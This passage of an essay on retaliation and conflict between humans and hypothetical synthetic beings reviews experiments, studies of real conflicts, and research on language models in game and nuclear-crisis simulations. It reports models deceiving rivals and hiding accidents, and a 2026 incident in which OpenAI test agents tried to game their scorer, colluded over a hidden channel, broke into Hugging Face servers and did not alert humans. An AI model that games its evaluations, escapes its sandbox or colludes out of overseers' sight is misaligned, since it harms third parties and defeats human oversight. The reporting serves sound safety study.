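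To find out why, the researchers tested 12 more people one at a time. The motor pressed on the left index finger, and the volunteer then tried to reproduce the force. People who pressed on the finger directly with their other hand pushed too hard, because the brain predicts what its own movements will feel like and discounts part of the sensation. A push feels about half as strong to the person making it. People who used a joystick to control the motor came much closer. So each player in the pairs pressed too hard while trying to match the push they had felt, and each could truthfully complain that the other had pushed harder.

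The force grew by about 90% per cycle (1.38 × 1.38 = 1.90), compared with 44% in the last section's example of exaggerated losses, although the players weren't angry and had nothing to fight over.

Six pairs is a tiny sample, but later work supports the explanation. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* (2025) describes the overshoot as consistent in healthy people but absent when they use a joystick or slider. *Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch* (2023) also found that touch feels weaker when people produce it themselves.

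The joystick result limits how far this finding applies to war. A minister who orders a missile strike feels no push, so this sensory bias can't be what makes wars escalate, and synthetics need not share it. But any bias that makes a side's own blows seem lighter than the enemy's will also make retaliation escalate.

### Punishing people who did nothing

People in the finger-pressing study returned each push to the person who had made it, but in wars people often retaliate against somebody else. Lickel, Miller and colleagues (2006), in *Vicarious Retribution*, define the term as retaliation in which someone who was not harmed avenges a member of their own group by attacking a member of the other group who had no part in the original offence. The shackling of prisoners in 1942 fits this definition almost exactly.

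Avengers sometimes believe the whole group is guilty, but people can also approve of revenge against someone they consider innocent. By an old custom in baseball, when a pitcher deliberately hits a batter with the ball, the other team's pitcher may hit one of the offender's teammates in return. Cushman, Durwin and Lively asked Americans about this custom and found that those who approved of it tended not to hold the teammate morally responsible for anything. If that is common outside sport, proving that the victims are innocent will not always stop a reprisal, because the avenger may already believe it.

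*Justice Concerns and Collective Apologies* cites several experiments in which people were more willing to punish another member of an offender's group when they closely associated that member with the offender. Copies of one AI model share a name, a maker and nearly all their behaviour, so humans would probably find it very easy to punish one copy for what another did, whether or not that was fair. The research doesn't show whether synthetics would feel the same way about humans.

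Showing people that they blame groups inconsistently can reduce this kind of blame, which bears on the argument about judging groups by their own standards. In *Interventions highlighting hypocrisy reduce collective blame of Muslims*, Emile Bruneau, Nour Kteily and Emily Falk tried many ways of persuading Americans not to blame all Muslims for terrorist attacks by a few. Most failed. The one that worked pointed out that they did not blame all Christians or all white Americans for crimes by individual members. It worked again when the researchers repeated the test on new people, and an interactive version also reduced hostility towards Muslims.

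Here, an appeal to consistency made participants more lenient, because they extended to Muslims the standard they already applied to themselves. A synthetic that says "you judged us all by one offender, so we will judge you all by one" also appeals to consistency, but it has picked the worse of the two standards. Answering a questionnaire or making a small choice in a study is very different from deciding to kill someone.

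### Fear and spite

People might attack another group because they hate it or because they expect it to attack them. The two motives are hard to distinguish in a real war, where both sides claim self-defence. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, built a game that separates them.

Two strangers each get 1,500 yen. For 60 seconds, either can press a button that makes the other lose 1,000 yen and costs the presser 100. Only the first press counts, so whoever presses first is safe from retaliation. If nobody presses, both keep everything. Nobody can make money by attacking a peaceful player, but an attacker ends up far ahead of the victim, which is what a spiteful player would want.

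When both players had a button, almost half pressed it. When only one had a button, and so had nothing to fear from the other, 1 player in 26 pressed it. Nearly all the aggression in this game therefore came from fear.

The fear was also justified. If a player thinks the other will attack with probability q, and each is equally likely to be quicker, holding back earns an average of 1,500 − 1,000q yen and attacking earns 1,400 − 450q. Attacking is better once q is above about 18%. Almost half the players attacked, so people who held back did worse on average than people who attacked, even though everyone would have done best if nobody had pressed the button. Mutual fear can therefore sustain itself even among people who bear each other no ill will.

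The result partly depends on the stakes. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated the game with 176 Japanese students, who each had 1,000 yen (about $9) and could lose 500. Only 19.3% attacked. By the same calculation, attacking paid off only if the chance of being attacked was above one in three, so those who attacked were too frightened and lost money on average as a result. Thirty percent of men attacked, compared with about 5% of women.

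The same study divided the students into groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The students attacked members of their own group and the other group at exactly the same rate. The rates were also close in the 2013 experiment, where 29% attacked their own group and 32% attacked the other. But with 176 players, the later study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more.

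### When a group faces one person

Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, had 399 students play the game alone or in groups of three. Everyone had 500 yen, an attack cost each attacker 100, and each victim lost 400. People did not attack groups more often than individuals, though the researchers had expected them to because groups seem more threatening. The attack rates below follow from the test statistics in the article.

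| Attacker | Opponent | Share that attacked |
|---|---|---|
| One person | One person | 42% |
| One person | Group of three | 34% |
| Group of three | One person | 72% |
| Group of three | Group of three | 44% |

The groups struck even though they weren't stronger than the lone players. Each side had one button, and a lone player who pressed it first took 1,200 yen from the group, while a group could take only 400 from the lone player. Mifune and colleagues suggest that the groups may have struck because they had more to lose, or because they wrongly assumed that a lone player would be terrified and press first.

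Both sides misjudged each other. With these payoffs, attacking is worthwhile if the chance of being attacked is above 40%. The lone players attacked groups only 34% of the time, so groups would have earned slightly more by waiting. The groups attacked 72% of the time, so lone players who waited would have earned more by attacking. If something similar happened between humans and synthetics, the side with more to lose might be more dangerous, even if it fought no better.

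### Real groups and real grudges

A shared taste for Klee gives people little reason to fight another group, but *War or Peace?* describes a version of the experiment based on nationality, in which students from the United States, China and Japan faced opponents from each of the three countries. (Gries, in *How Defensive Aggression Contributes to Great Power Conflict*, gives the numbers as 115 Americans, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese.) The researchers then added a purely defensive button. In every country, most of the students who had chosen to attack switched to it, whatever their opponent's nationality.

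But old enmities still showed. Chinese and Japanese students were more likely to stick with the attack button against each other than against Americans. Of the Chinese students, 15% chose to attack a Japanese opponent when they could have defended themselves instead, and 24% of the Japanese students did so against a Chinese opponent. *Does the Presence of Immigrants Increase Perceived Threat?*, a preregistered study of 1,153 Japanese people, used a game based on this one and found no significant difference between people facing an immigrant and people facing another Japanese person.

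Other games let people help their own group without hurting anyone. In Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv's *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation* (2008), players could put money into one of two pools. Both benefited their own group, but the second also harmed the rival group. In most experiments with this game, people overwhelmingly choose the pool that only helps their own group. Weisel and Böhm tried it with football fans and supporters of political parties, who might be expected to enjoy hurting their rivals, and found that they were generally reluctant to do so.

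In *What Makes People Go to War?* (2016), Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk varied whether groups were attacking or defending in a conflict. The wish to protect their own group led people both to retaliate and to strike first at a group that might attack. When the researchers removed the threat, aggression fell sharply and the groups reached complete peace. Weisel and Zultan found that people contributed to the fight when they thought their group was in danger, but kept their money when they thought they themselves were.

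The largest recent study points the same way. *The psychology of offensive and defensive intergroup violence* (Kunst, Becker and Studzinska, 2026) reports a preregistered survey in 58 countries, in which the intention to use violence to defend one's group was far more common than the intention to use it to dominate others. However, the survey relies on what people say about themselves, and many conquerors have also claimed to be defending someone.

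These findings suggest that fear is the main cause of human aggression between groups, but the strike game leaves out greed, because an attacker never earns more than under mutual peace. In a different game, the attacker can take whatever the defender has not spent on defence. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* used this game in 51 countries, with stakes of about ten minutes' average wages. Participants spent money on trying to take from each other, and they spent more on the contest against members of their own group than against outsiders. Removing fear may therefore be enough to prevent attacks when there is nothing to take, but it may not be enough if humans and synthetic beings want the same resources, such as electricity.

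Students playing for the price of lunch are also poor stand-ins for governments, since they can't talk to each other beforehand and no lives are at stake. The games are useful for showing which motives are present at all, but only in humans.

### Israelis and Palestinians

Data from real conflicts avoid the problem of low stakes but make causes much harder to establish. Researchers have argued most over the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in September 2000. By January 2005 it had killed more than 3,200 Palestinians and about 1,000 Israelis.

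In *The Cycle of Violence?*, Jaeger and Paserman (2008) used daily death counts to test whether Israelis and Palestinians were responding to each other's violence. They checked whether the number of Israelis who had died in the previous two weeks helped predict how many Palestinians would die on a given day, and the reverse. Statisticians call this Granger causality, though it is a test of prediction. They found that Israel responded predictably to Palestinian violence but found no such pattern in the other direction, and concluded that the popular picture of tit for tat was wrong.

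A missing pattern is hard to interpret because violence can have opposite effects. According to Jaeger and Paserman's 2005 draft, an attack can provoke revenge, deter the victims from hitting back, or destroy their ability to do so. If some Palestinian groups sought revenge while others lacked the means, the two effects might cancel out in the figures. Jaeger and Paserman found little direct sign of deterrence or lost capacity, but they could measure only the net effect.

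Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher (2010), in *Both sides retaliate in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, objected to counting deaths, because many Palestinian attacks were rockets fired from Gaza, most of which killed nobody. When they counted the rockets, Palestinians also appeared to retaliate. Golan and Rosenblatt (2011), in *Revisiting the statistical analysis of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict*, questioned the statistics, partly because daily deaths don't follow the bell curve that the standard tests assume. Haushofer and colleagues reworked the analysis and stood by their conclusion.

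Asali, Abu-Qarn and Beenstock, in *The Cycle of Violence in the Second Intifada*, then found retaliation by both sides without counting rockets. Jaeger and Paserman had looked back 14 days. A standard procedure for choosing the period gave eight days, which strengthened the evidence for Palestinian retaliation. The p-value of 0.072 still missed the usual threshold of 0.05, though other versions of the test gave clearer results.

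On balance, the evidence suggests that both Israelis and Palestinians retaliated, but with very unequal effects. Asali and colleagues calculated how many people each side eventually killed for each of its own dead, assuming the other side didn't respond again. With Jaeger and Paserman's original set-up, they got 1.32 for Israel and 0.094 for the Palestinians, a ratio of 14 to 1. This ratio doesn't measure how much each side wanted revenge, because Israel could strike quickly and had a single command, while Palestinians faced checkpoints, had many separate armed groups and saw many of their attacks fail. Deaths are a bad guide to which side is retaliating when one side fights far more efficiently.

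On these estimates, one Israeli death led to 1.32 Palestinian deaths, which led to about 0.12 more Israeli deaths (1.32 × 0.094). Each full cycle was therefore about an eighth of the size of the one before. Revenge alone would have died out quickly, and the conflict continued because people kept starting new attacks for other reasons. These figures are averages, and some months were far deadlier, such as March 2002, when more than 100 Israelis and close to 250 Palestinians died. They also leave out injuries and rockets. Still, they suggest that retaliation doesn't always escalate as it did in the finger-pressing experiment.

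Israel's response also varied with the faction that claimed an attack. In *Israel, the Palestinian Factions, and the Cycle of Violence*, Jaeger and Paserman report that Palestinian deaths rose after killings of Israelis claimed by groups linked to Fatah, the ruling party, but they found no similar link for killings claimed by Hamas and other factions. They suspect the difference reflects each faction's position in the bargaining over a two-state solution, which would make the retaliation look more like strategy than blind rage.

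Words may provoke violence too. *Verbal attacks on terrorist groups increase violence against civilians* found that foreign governments' condemnations of the Islamic State tended to come both before and after increases in its attacks on civilians. The title states a causal link that the method can't establish, since a coming battle could cause both the speeches and the attacks.

### Shelling in Chechnya and bombing in Vietnam

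*Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Jason Lyall, 2009) examines Russian artillery fire on Chechen villages between 2000 and 2005. Russian gunners often fired with little regard to what each village had done, so the shelling was close to random. Lyall matched shelled villages with similar ones that were not shelled, and compared rebel attacks before and after. Attacks from the shelled villages fell by 24% relative to the others, though most people would expect indiscriminate violence to create more enemies.

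Retaliation is evidently not automatic, even after an outrage. Rebels may have lost men or supplies, or villagers may have begged them to go elsewhere, in which case some of the violence just moved. The study doesn't show which of these happened. It also measures attacks over a short period, so it would miss a boy who watched his village burn and took up arms ten years later.

In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubín found the opposite effect when they studied American bombing in South Vietnam. American planners used security scores for hamlets, which a computer calculated and rounded to whole grades. Hamlets just above and just below a rounding threshold were almost identical but received different amounts of bombing, and more bombing led to more communist activity. Both studies are well designed, so the most likely explanation is that the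 effect of brutality depends on the circumstances, such as whether the survivors have a strong organisation to join.

The first study supports the idea that a synthetic could frighten humans into submission, but the second gives reason for caution. Neither study shows how synthetics would respond to an attack on a data centre.

### How often neighbours fight

The studies so far cover only groups that were already in conflict or that a researcher had put in a position to fight. This sample is biased for judging whether two different groups must fight, because it leaves out peaceful neighbours.

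In *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, Fearon and Laitin estimated how many pairs of ethnic groups in sub-Saharan Africa could have fought in the two decades from 1960, and compared that with how many did. In a given year, only about one potential case in 2,000 turned into ethnic violence. At the time, new states with arbitrary borders were struggling to govern, and outsiders often described the continent as a patchwork of tribal hatreds.

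Riot deaths in India were similarly concentrated. Ashutosh Varshney's *Ethnic Conflict and Civil Society* (2001) examined riots between Hindus and Muslims from 1950 to 1995. Eight cities with less than a fifth of India's urban population had nearly half the deaths. Villages, where most Indians lived, had under 4%. Newspapers report the riots but not the thousands of places that stayed peaceful, which makes violence seem normal.

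These figures refute the idea that difference alone leads to war, but even a small yearly risk adds up over time. At 1 in 2,000 a year, a pair of groups has about a 5% chance of violence in a century and a 50% chance after nearly 1,400 years, if the rate stays constant and each year is independent. The risk also rises with the number of places where the groups meet. If humans and synthetics lived side by side in 1,000 communities with the same risk, the chance of violence somewhere in any one year would be about 39%. Most of that violence would be local and fall far short of war.

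The African rate may also be too low to apply to humans and synthetics. Many of the paired groups hardly dealt with each other. They lived under governments that could police them, however badly, whereas humans and synthetics might accept no common authority. And the count leaves out peoples whom their neighbours had wiped out or absorbed before 1960, which are the cases most relevant to a very unequal encounter.

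### How people treat artificial partners

A few experiments in which the other player is a machine suggest that people are less vengeful towards machines than towards other people, but also less fair.

The evidence on revenge comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing, so someone who turns down $2 gives up money to punish the other player. In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (2003), Alan Sanfey and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 people as they responded to offers. The participants rejected unfair offers more often when they believed a person had made them than when they believed a computer had. Perhaps people don't feel insulted by a computer. They might punish it as readily as a person if they thought it meant to cheat them,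 as they would think of a hostile synthetic.

*Algorithm exploitation* (2021), by Jurgis Karpus and colleagues, reports nine experiments on fairness with nearly 2,000 people, using several standard games in which each player can cooperate or take advantage of the other. People expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one, but they were less willing to cooperate in return and exploited the AI more. This suggests that well-behaved synthetics would not automatically be treated well. The people in these games did not mistrust the AI, so proof of its good intentions would not have solved the problem.

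Experience of a partner's good behaviour doesn't necessarily overcome bias either. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had nearly 700 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a computer program, and sometimes misled them about which it was. The program was better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only when people thought it was human. Those who knew they were playing a program cooperated less, even after many rounds of good behaviour by the program.

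But this tendency varies between countries. Karpus and another group of colleagues compared Americans with Japanese people in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025). The Americans again exploited machines more than humans, while the Japanese treated the two much the same. The machines in all these studies also had nothing at stake. They couldn't spend the money, suffer a loss or remember the insult, and many participants presumably knew it, so exploiting them may have seemed no worse than beating a computer at chess. If synthetics had goals of their own and could retaliate, exploiting them would be crueller and more dangerous, and nobody can tell from these games how quickly people would change their habits.

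## What language models do in conflict games and simulated crises

The experiments with artificial partners measured how people treat a machine, but other researchers have studied how language models themselves behave. They describe a game to a model in writing, ask it to explain its reasoning and choose a move, tell it what the other player did, and repeat. Language models are the nearest thing to synthetic beings that anyone can test, although most of them play a country or an anonymous opponent.

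### Attack and forgiveness in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using the payoffs from the table in the first section. In most of them, two language models competed with ten simple programs, including tit for tat, a grim trigger and one that moved at random. Between phases, each player gained or lost copies depending on its score.

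Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, and the models knew that chance. Against tit for tat, peace is worth keeping only if the chance of another round is at least two in three, so it was worth keeping when that chance was 90% or 75%, but not when it was 25%. The table shows how often two of the models kept the peace.

| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
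|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% |
| 75% | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 2% | 96% |

Google's Gemini did roughly what the theory recommends, but OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini became more peaceful in a tournament where matches were expected to last only 1.33 rounds on average. GPT-4o-mini was eliminated by the third phase, while Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places. Gemini made one of its rare peaceful moves in that tournament after miscalculating the average match length as four rounds and concluding that building trust was worthwhile. This suggests that its written reasoning affected its choices.

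The last tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and set the chance of another round at 90%. When both sides had kept the peace in the previous round, all three models kept it again about 99% of the time. After an attack they behaved very differently, and the next table shows how often each model chose peace in the following round.

| Model | After an attack on it | After its own unanswered attack | After both attacked |
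|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 65% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47% | 32% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 16% | 15% |

These rates imply how well each model would deter an opponent from attacking once and then returning to peace. The attacker gains 2 points immediately. Allowing for the chance that the match ends, retaliation then takes away an average of about 1.5 points if the victim is Claude, 3.6 if it is GPT-4o-mini and 10 if it is Gemini, so the attacker would come out ahead only against Claude.

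But Gemini would be bad at ending a feud. If two copies of it were attacking each other, each would offer peace 15% of the time, so both would offer it together in only about one round in 44. The rates are averages over very different opponents, though, and a model might respond differently to a persistent attacker.

The models also responded to accidents by forgiving more, in line with the theory of forgiveness. When Payne and Alloui-Cros kept putting the random program back into the population, GPT-4o-mini's rate of forgiving an attack rose from 16% to 23%, and Gemini's from 3% to 11%. The researchers ran each tournament only once, with small, cheap models that are now old, so the small differences may be due to chance, but the gap between 2% and 96% is not.

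### Are models more peaceful than people?

Language models usually cooperate more than people in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites four recent papers in which they did so much more often, across a range of games. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), which collects such comparisons, lists one by Brookins and DeBacker in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of single-round prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. The human figure comes from earlier studies, so the two groups did not play under identical conditions.

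*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), by contrast, found that people adapted more slowly than the best model when an opponent suddenly changed strategy, but cooperated more in the long run. This is weak evidence because the experiment included only ten people.

Two peaceful sides can still fail to coordinate. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* also lists a study in which models did worse than people at the "battle of the sexes", a game in which both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. Enemies trying to settle on a border without talking face a similar problem. The survey found no published comparison of models and people in contests where rivals use up resources to win a prize, which resemble war more closely than the prisoner's dilemma does.

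### From trade talks to nuclear strikes

Crisis simulations offer models more options than peace or attack. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of one model each govern a fictional country. On each of 14 simulated days, the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade negotiations to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers ran the simulation with each of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

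All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even when the scenario began without a conflict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and Xu and colleagues found similar results with 12 newer models in 2025. The danger came from occasional extreme actions that were hard to predict.

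Comparisons between models and people in such crises have had mixed results. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes them as saying that the models' responses "can be more aggressive", which doesn't mean they always are.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four simulated crises based on real ones. The models' choices were similar to people's in the base rounds but diverged over time. They mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, and seldom reasoned about how to beat an adversary.

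### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In the most detailed recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the models constantly reasoned about their adversaries. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then publicly signaled what it would do and chose an action, which didn't have to match the signal. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory. A big enough lead in territory won the game outright.

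| Model | Games at or above the level of nuclear use | Games at or above the level of threatening cities | Games with all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side reached the level of nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games. This count slightly overstates how often they fired nuclear weapons, because two of the actions above that level are threats. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war. Both all-out wars in its row resulted from accidents, which Payne had programmed to occasionally replace a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. Gemini chose all-out war once.

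The models never chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 available actions, some of which were purely symbolic. The most accommodating action they chose, returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9% of actions. Payne counted 285 conditional threats, and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. We can't tell whether the threats had any effect without knowing how often rivals de-escalated when they hadn't been threatened.

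Claude's actions matched its signals 72% of the time, GPT-5.2's 75% and Gemini's 50%. Claude's actions mostly matched its signals when little was at stake, but when it chose a higher-level action, that action went beyond its signal in 60% to 70% of cases. Payne calls this deception, and the models did write about misleading their rivals. But a rival saw each signal only after the turn, together with the action. A false signal therefore couldn't disguise that turn's move, though it could damage or exploit a reputation.

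The models also tried to exploit accidents. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one, and it could have told its rival so in a public statement, as the German soldier did in the trenches. In several of the passages Payne quotes, the model instead planned to let its rival keep believing that the escalation was deliberate.

### The effect of a deadline

Nine of the games could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the long games and lost all four it played against other models. In the games with deadlines, it reached the level of nuclear use every time and won six of eight.

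In one game over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat, then launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Rivals that had come to expect restraint from it were unprepared. A fixed last turn removes the threat of later retaliation, much as a low chance of another round weakens it in the prisoner's dilemma.

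The change in GPT-5.2's win record could be luck. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The change in how far it escalated is harder to attribute to luck. GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in one of its four long games against other models and in all eight games with a deadline, a split that would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

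But the two sets of games differed in more than deadlines, as Payne acknowledges. The long games were about alliances and shifts in power. In some of the games with deadlines, the models read that their state was about to be destroyed. The instructions for one included the line "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate", and those for another included "all options must be considered". A fair test of the deadline's effect would run the same story with and without it.

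### A game that rewards escalation

Payne's rules partly explain what the models did. A side that conceded while its rival pressed on would lose territory, and territory decided the winner, so refusing to yield was often just good play.

The rules also removed the main reason for peace in the bargaining model, which is that war damages the prize. Nuclear war in Payne's game wore down both armies but destroyed no territory. The only penalty for all-out war was that the game ended in mutual destruction if both sides chose it on the same turn. In the contest over minerals, the winner took everything, so the two sides couldn't divide the prize either.

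Payne calls GPT-5.2 pathologically passive in the long games because it lost them. It might have been the best player if deaths had counted against a player's score.

Even under these rules, the outcome depended on which models played. Three pairs played the same alliance crisis. The game between Claude and Gemini lasted 16 turns and escalated to a threat to destroy cities. The game between GPT-5.2 and Claude lasted 19 turns and escalated to a nuclear attack on a military base. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for all 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, although one of them was slowly losing territory. The same incentives and story led to nuclear escalation with some pairs but not others, which counts against the strongest reading of "inevitable", at least for models in a game.

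Payne sees striking parallels between these styles and those in the earlier tournaments, but they are hard to see in Claude's case. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving player in the prisoner's dilemma, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached the level of nuclear use in more of its games than either rival. The newer model may be more aggressive, or the nuclear game may prompt behavior that the simpler game doesn't. Either way, one experiment with a company's model is a poor guide to how its next model will behave in a different conflict.

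### Humans and AIs as opponents

Evidence on whether models treat human and AI opponents differently seems to be scarce, and these experiments don't provide any. In the prisoner's dilemma tournaments, the instructions gave the rules, the chance of another round and the moves so far, but didn't specify what kind of opponent the model faced. Gemini was most peaceful in the last tournament, where most of the players were language models. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest it had inferred that its opponents were not simple automatons, but it more likely attacked less because fewer opponents attacked it.

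Rivera and colleagues told their models that AI also controlled the other nations, but they had no human-controlled nations for comparison, so their results can't show whether models favour other AIs. In *Playing Against the Machine*, 234 people play the prisoner's dilemma against either GPT-5.2 or another person, which tests whether people change their behaviour depending on the opponent. The reverse experiment would give a model identical opponents and tell it in half the matches that the opponent was human. This experiment could be small, since about a hundred matches of each kind would usually be enough to detect a fall in forgiveness from 60% to 40%.

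The tournaments show how models respond to bad treatment, but only within a single match. Every match began with a blank record, so a model couldn't retaliate for what an opponent had done in an earlier match or for an attack on one of its copies. In the nuclear crises, Payne's software kept reminding each model of its rival's worst betrayals, sometimes for more than ten turns, so part of any lasting distrust came from the game's design.

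### Reciting strategy and playing a part

Models' training data includes a great deal about the games researchers ask them to play. The prisoner's dilemma tournaments used the standard payoffs, and Gemini sometimes named tit for tat as a strategy with a good record. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models were reasoning rather than repeating their training data, partly because they faced new opponents and partly because models presumably trained on the same literature played so differently.

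The second argument is weak, since two students can memorise different parts of the same book. Gemini's mistake about the length of a match is better evidence, because a model that had memorised the right answer for a short game would have attacked. A stronger test would hide the dilemma in an unfamiliar story with different payoffs. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* lists work by Lorè and Heydari in which the framing changed how models played four such games.

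The nuclear crises give a model even more to imitate. The two leaders, a young, Harvard-educated president and an unpredictable party chief of humble origins, closely resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev. Gemini called its unpredictability a tool, often while playing the leader its instructions described as unpredictable. Claude's explanation for one early attack was that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Payne treats such passages as support for the theory that rising and declining powers seize their chances, but they are weak evidence for any theory because the model is repeating its instructions.

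He answers that every model played both leaders and kept its own style, and that identical instructions produced very different games. This shows that the models differ from one another, but any of them might still act differently without the Cold War script.

Small changes in the instructions may also affect how models behave. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* points out that Payne ran all his simulations in English, and asks whether the cultural associations of another language could make models more restrained. Rivera and colleagues caution that their instructions probably affected their results.

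A model may also work out that the crisis isn't real. Rivera and colleagues told the model that its actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation, but they named the countries after colours, which may have been a clue. A model that recognised a game would have no more reason to avoid a nuclear strike than a person playing a board game. But it might behave better than usual if it suspected a safety test. A record of its moves doesn't show which effect is stronger.

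Even a model that took the crisis seriously would be playing a government. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models respond to the causes of war that political scientists have proposed, says its main aim is not to claim that models mirror human leaders or states. It would be a larger claim to say that they mirror synthetic beings. Nobody in these games threatens to delete the model, offers it rights or competes with it for electricity. In Saklakov's model, an AI fights to escape the risk of shutdown, a motive that none of the players in these games had.

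The two sides are also far too evenly matched to show how a large difference in fighting efficiency would affect the models' behavior. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides have the same payoffs. In Payne's crises, one side starts with roughly one and a half times its rival's conventional power, but the rival has about a third more nuclear power. Researchers could easily give one side ten or a hundred times the other's strength and see whether models attack, bargain or hold back.

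## What AI systems have done, how people have responded, and what surveys expect

The simulated crises harmed nobody because the countries were fictional. In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be taking a test broke into a real company's systems without being told to. The attack had some, but not all, of the features of a war.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent was meant to work alone in a sealed environment and attack a target program through one specified flaw. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

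Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found a channel for leaving each other messages, and in five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of software. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July.

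*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined why the agents had joined in. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had an AI classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

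| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the test's automatic scorer, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

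Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions in its account. The two motives are hard to separate, and either way the agents were trying to pass a test.

The agents also misunderstood the test. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anybody.

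### How the agents worked together

Goldstein argued that AIs could fight humans without a government of their own, and the July attack supports the part of his argument about organisation. A few agents became coordinators and assigned tasks. Others introduced rules for claiming shared equipment or vetoing a plan, and some began signing their messages after one agent accidentally impersonated another. But one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, and went ahead when none replied.

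Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. One agreed to end its run for an experiment when others pressed it to, although it still had a very large computing budget left. A small fraction of agents kept to their own tasks, but the investigators noticed none that also urged others to do the work that would help everyone. Human armies use pay, discipline and loyalty to stop soldiers from leaving the fighting to others. The agents may have cooperated more readily because about 95% of those in the attack were copies of one model, and because OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings.

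Over 90% of the agents that had already been using the message channel for several hours quickly joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". At least one refused because it considered the attack malicious. In another case, an agent asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first obeyed.

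That veto is a small example of in-group policing, but the group did very little of it. No agent alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

### Was there a cause against humans?

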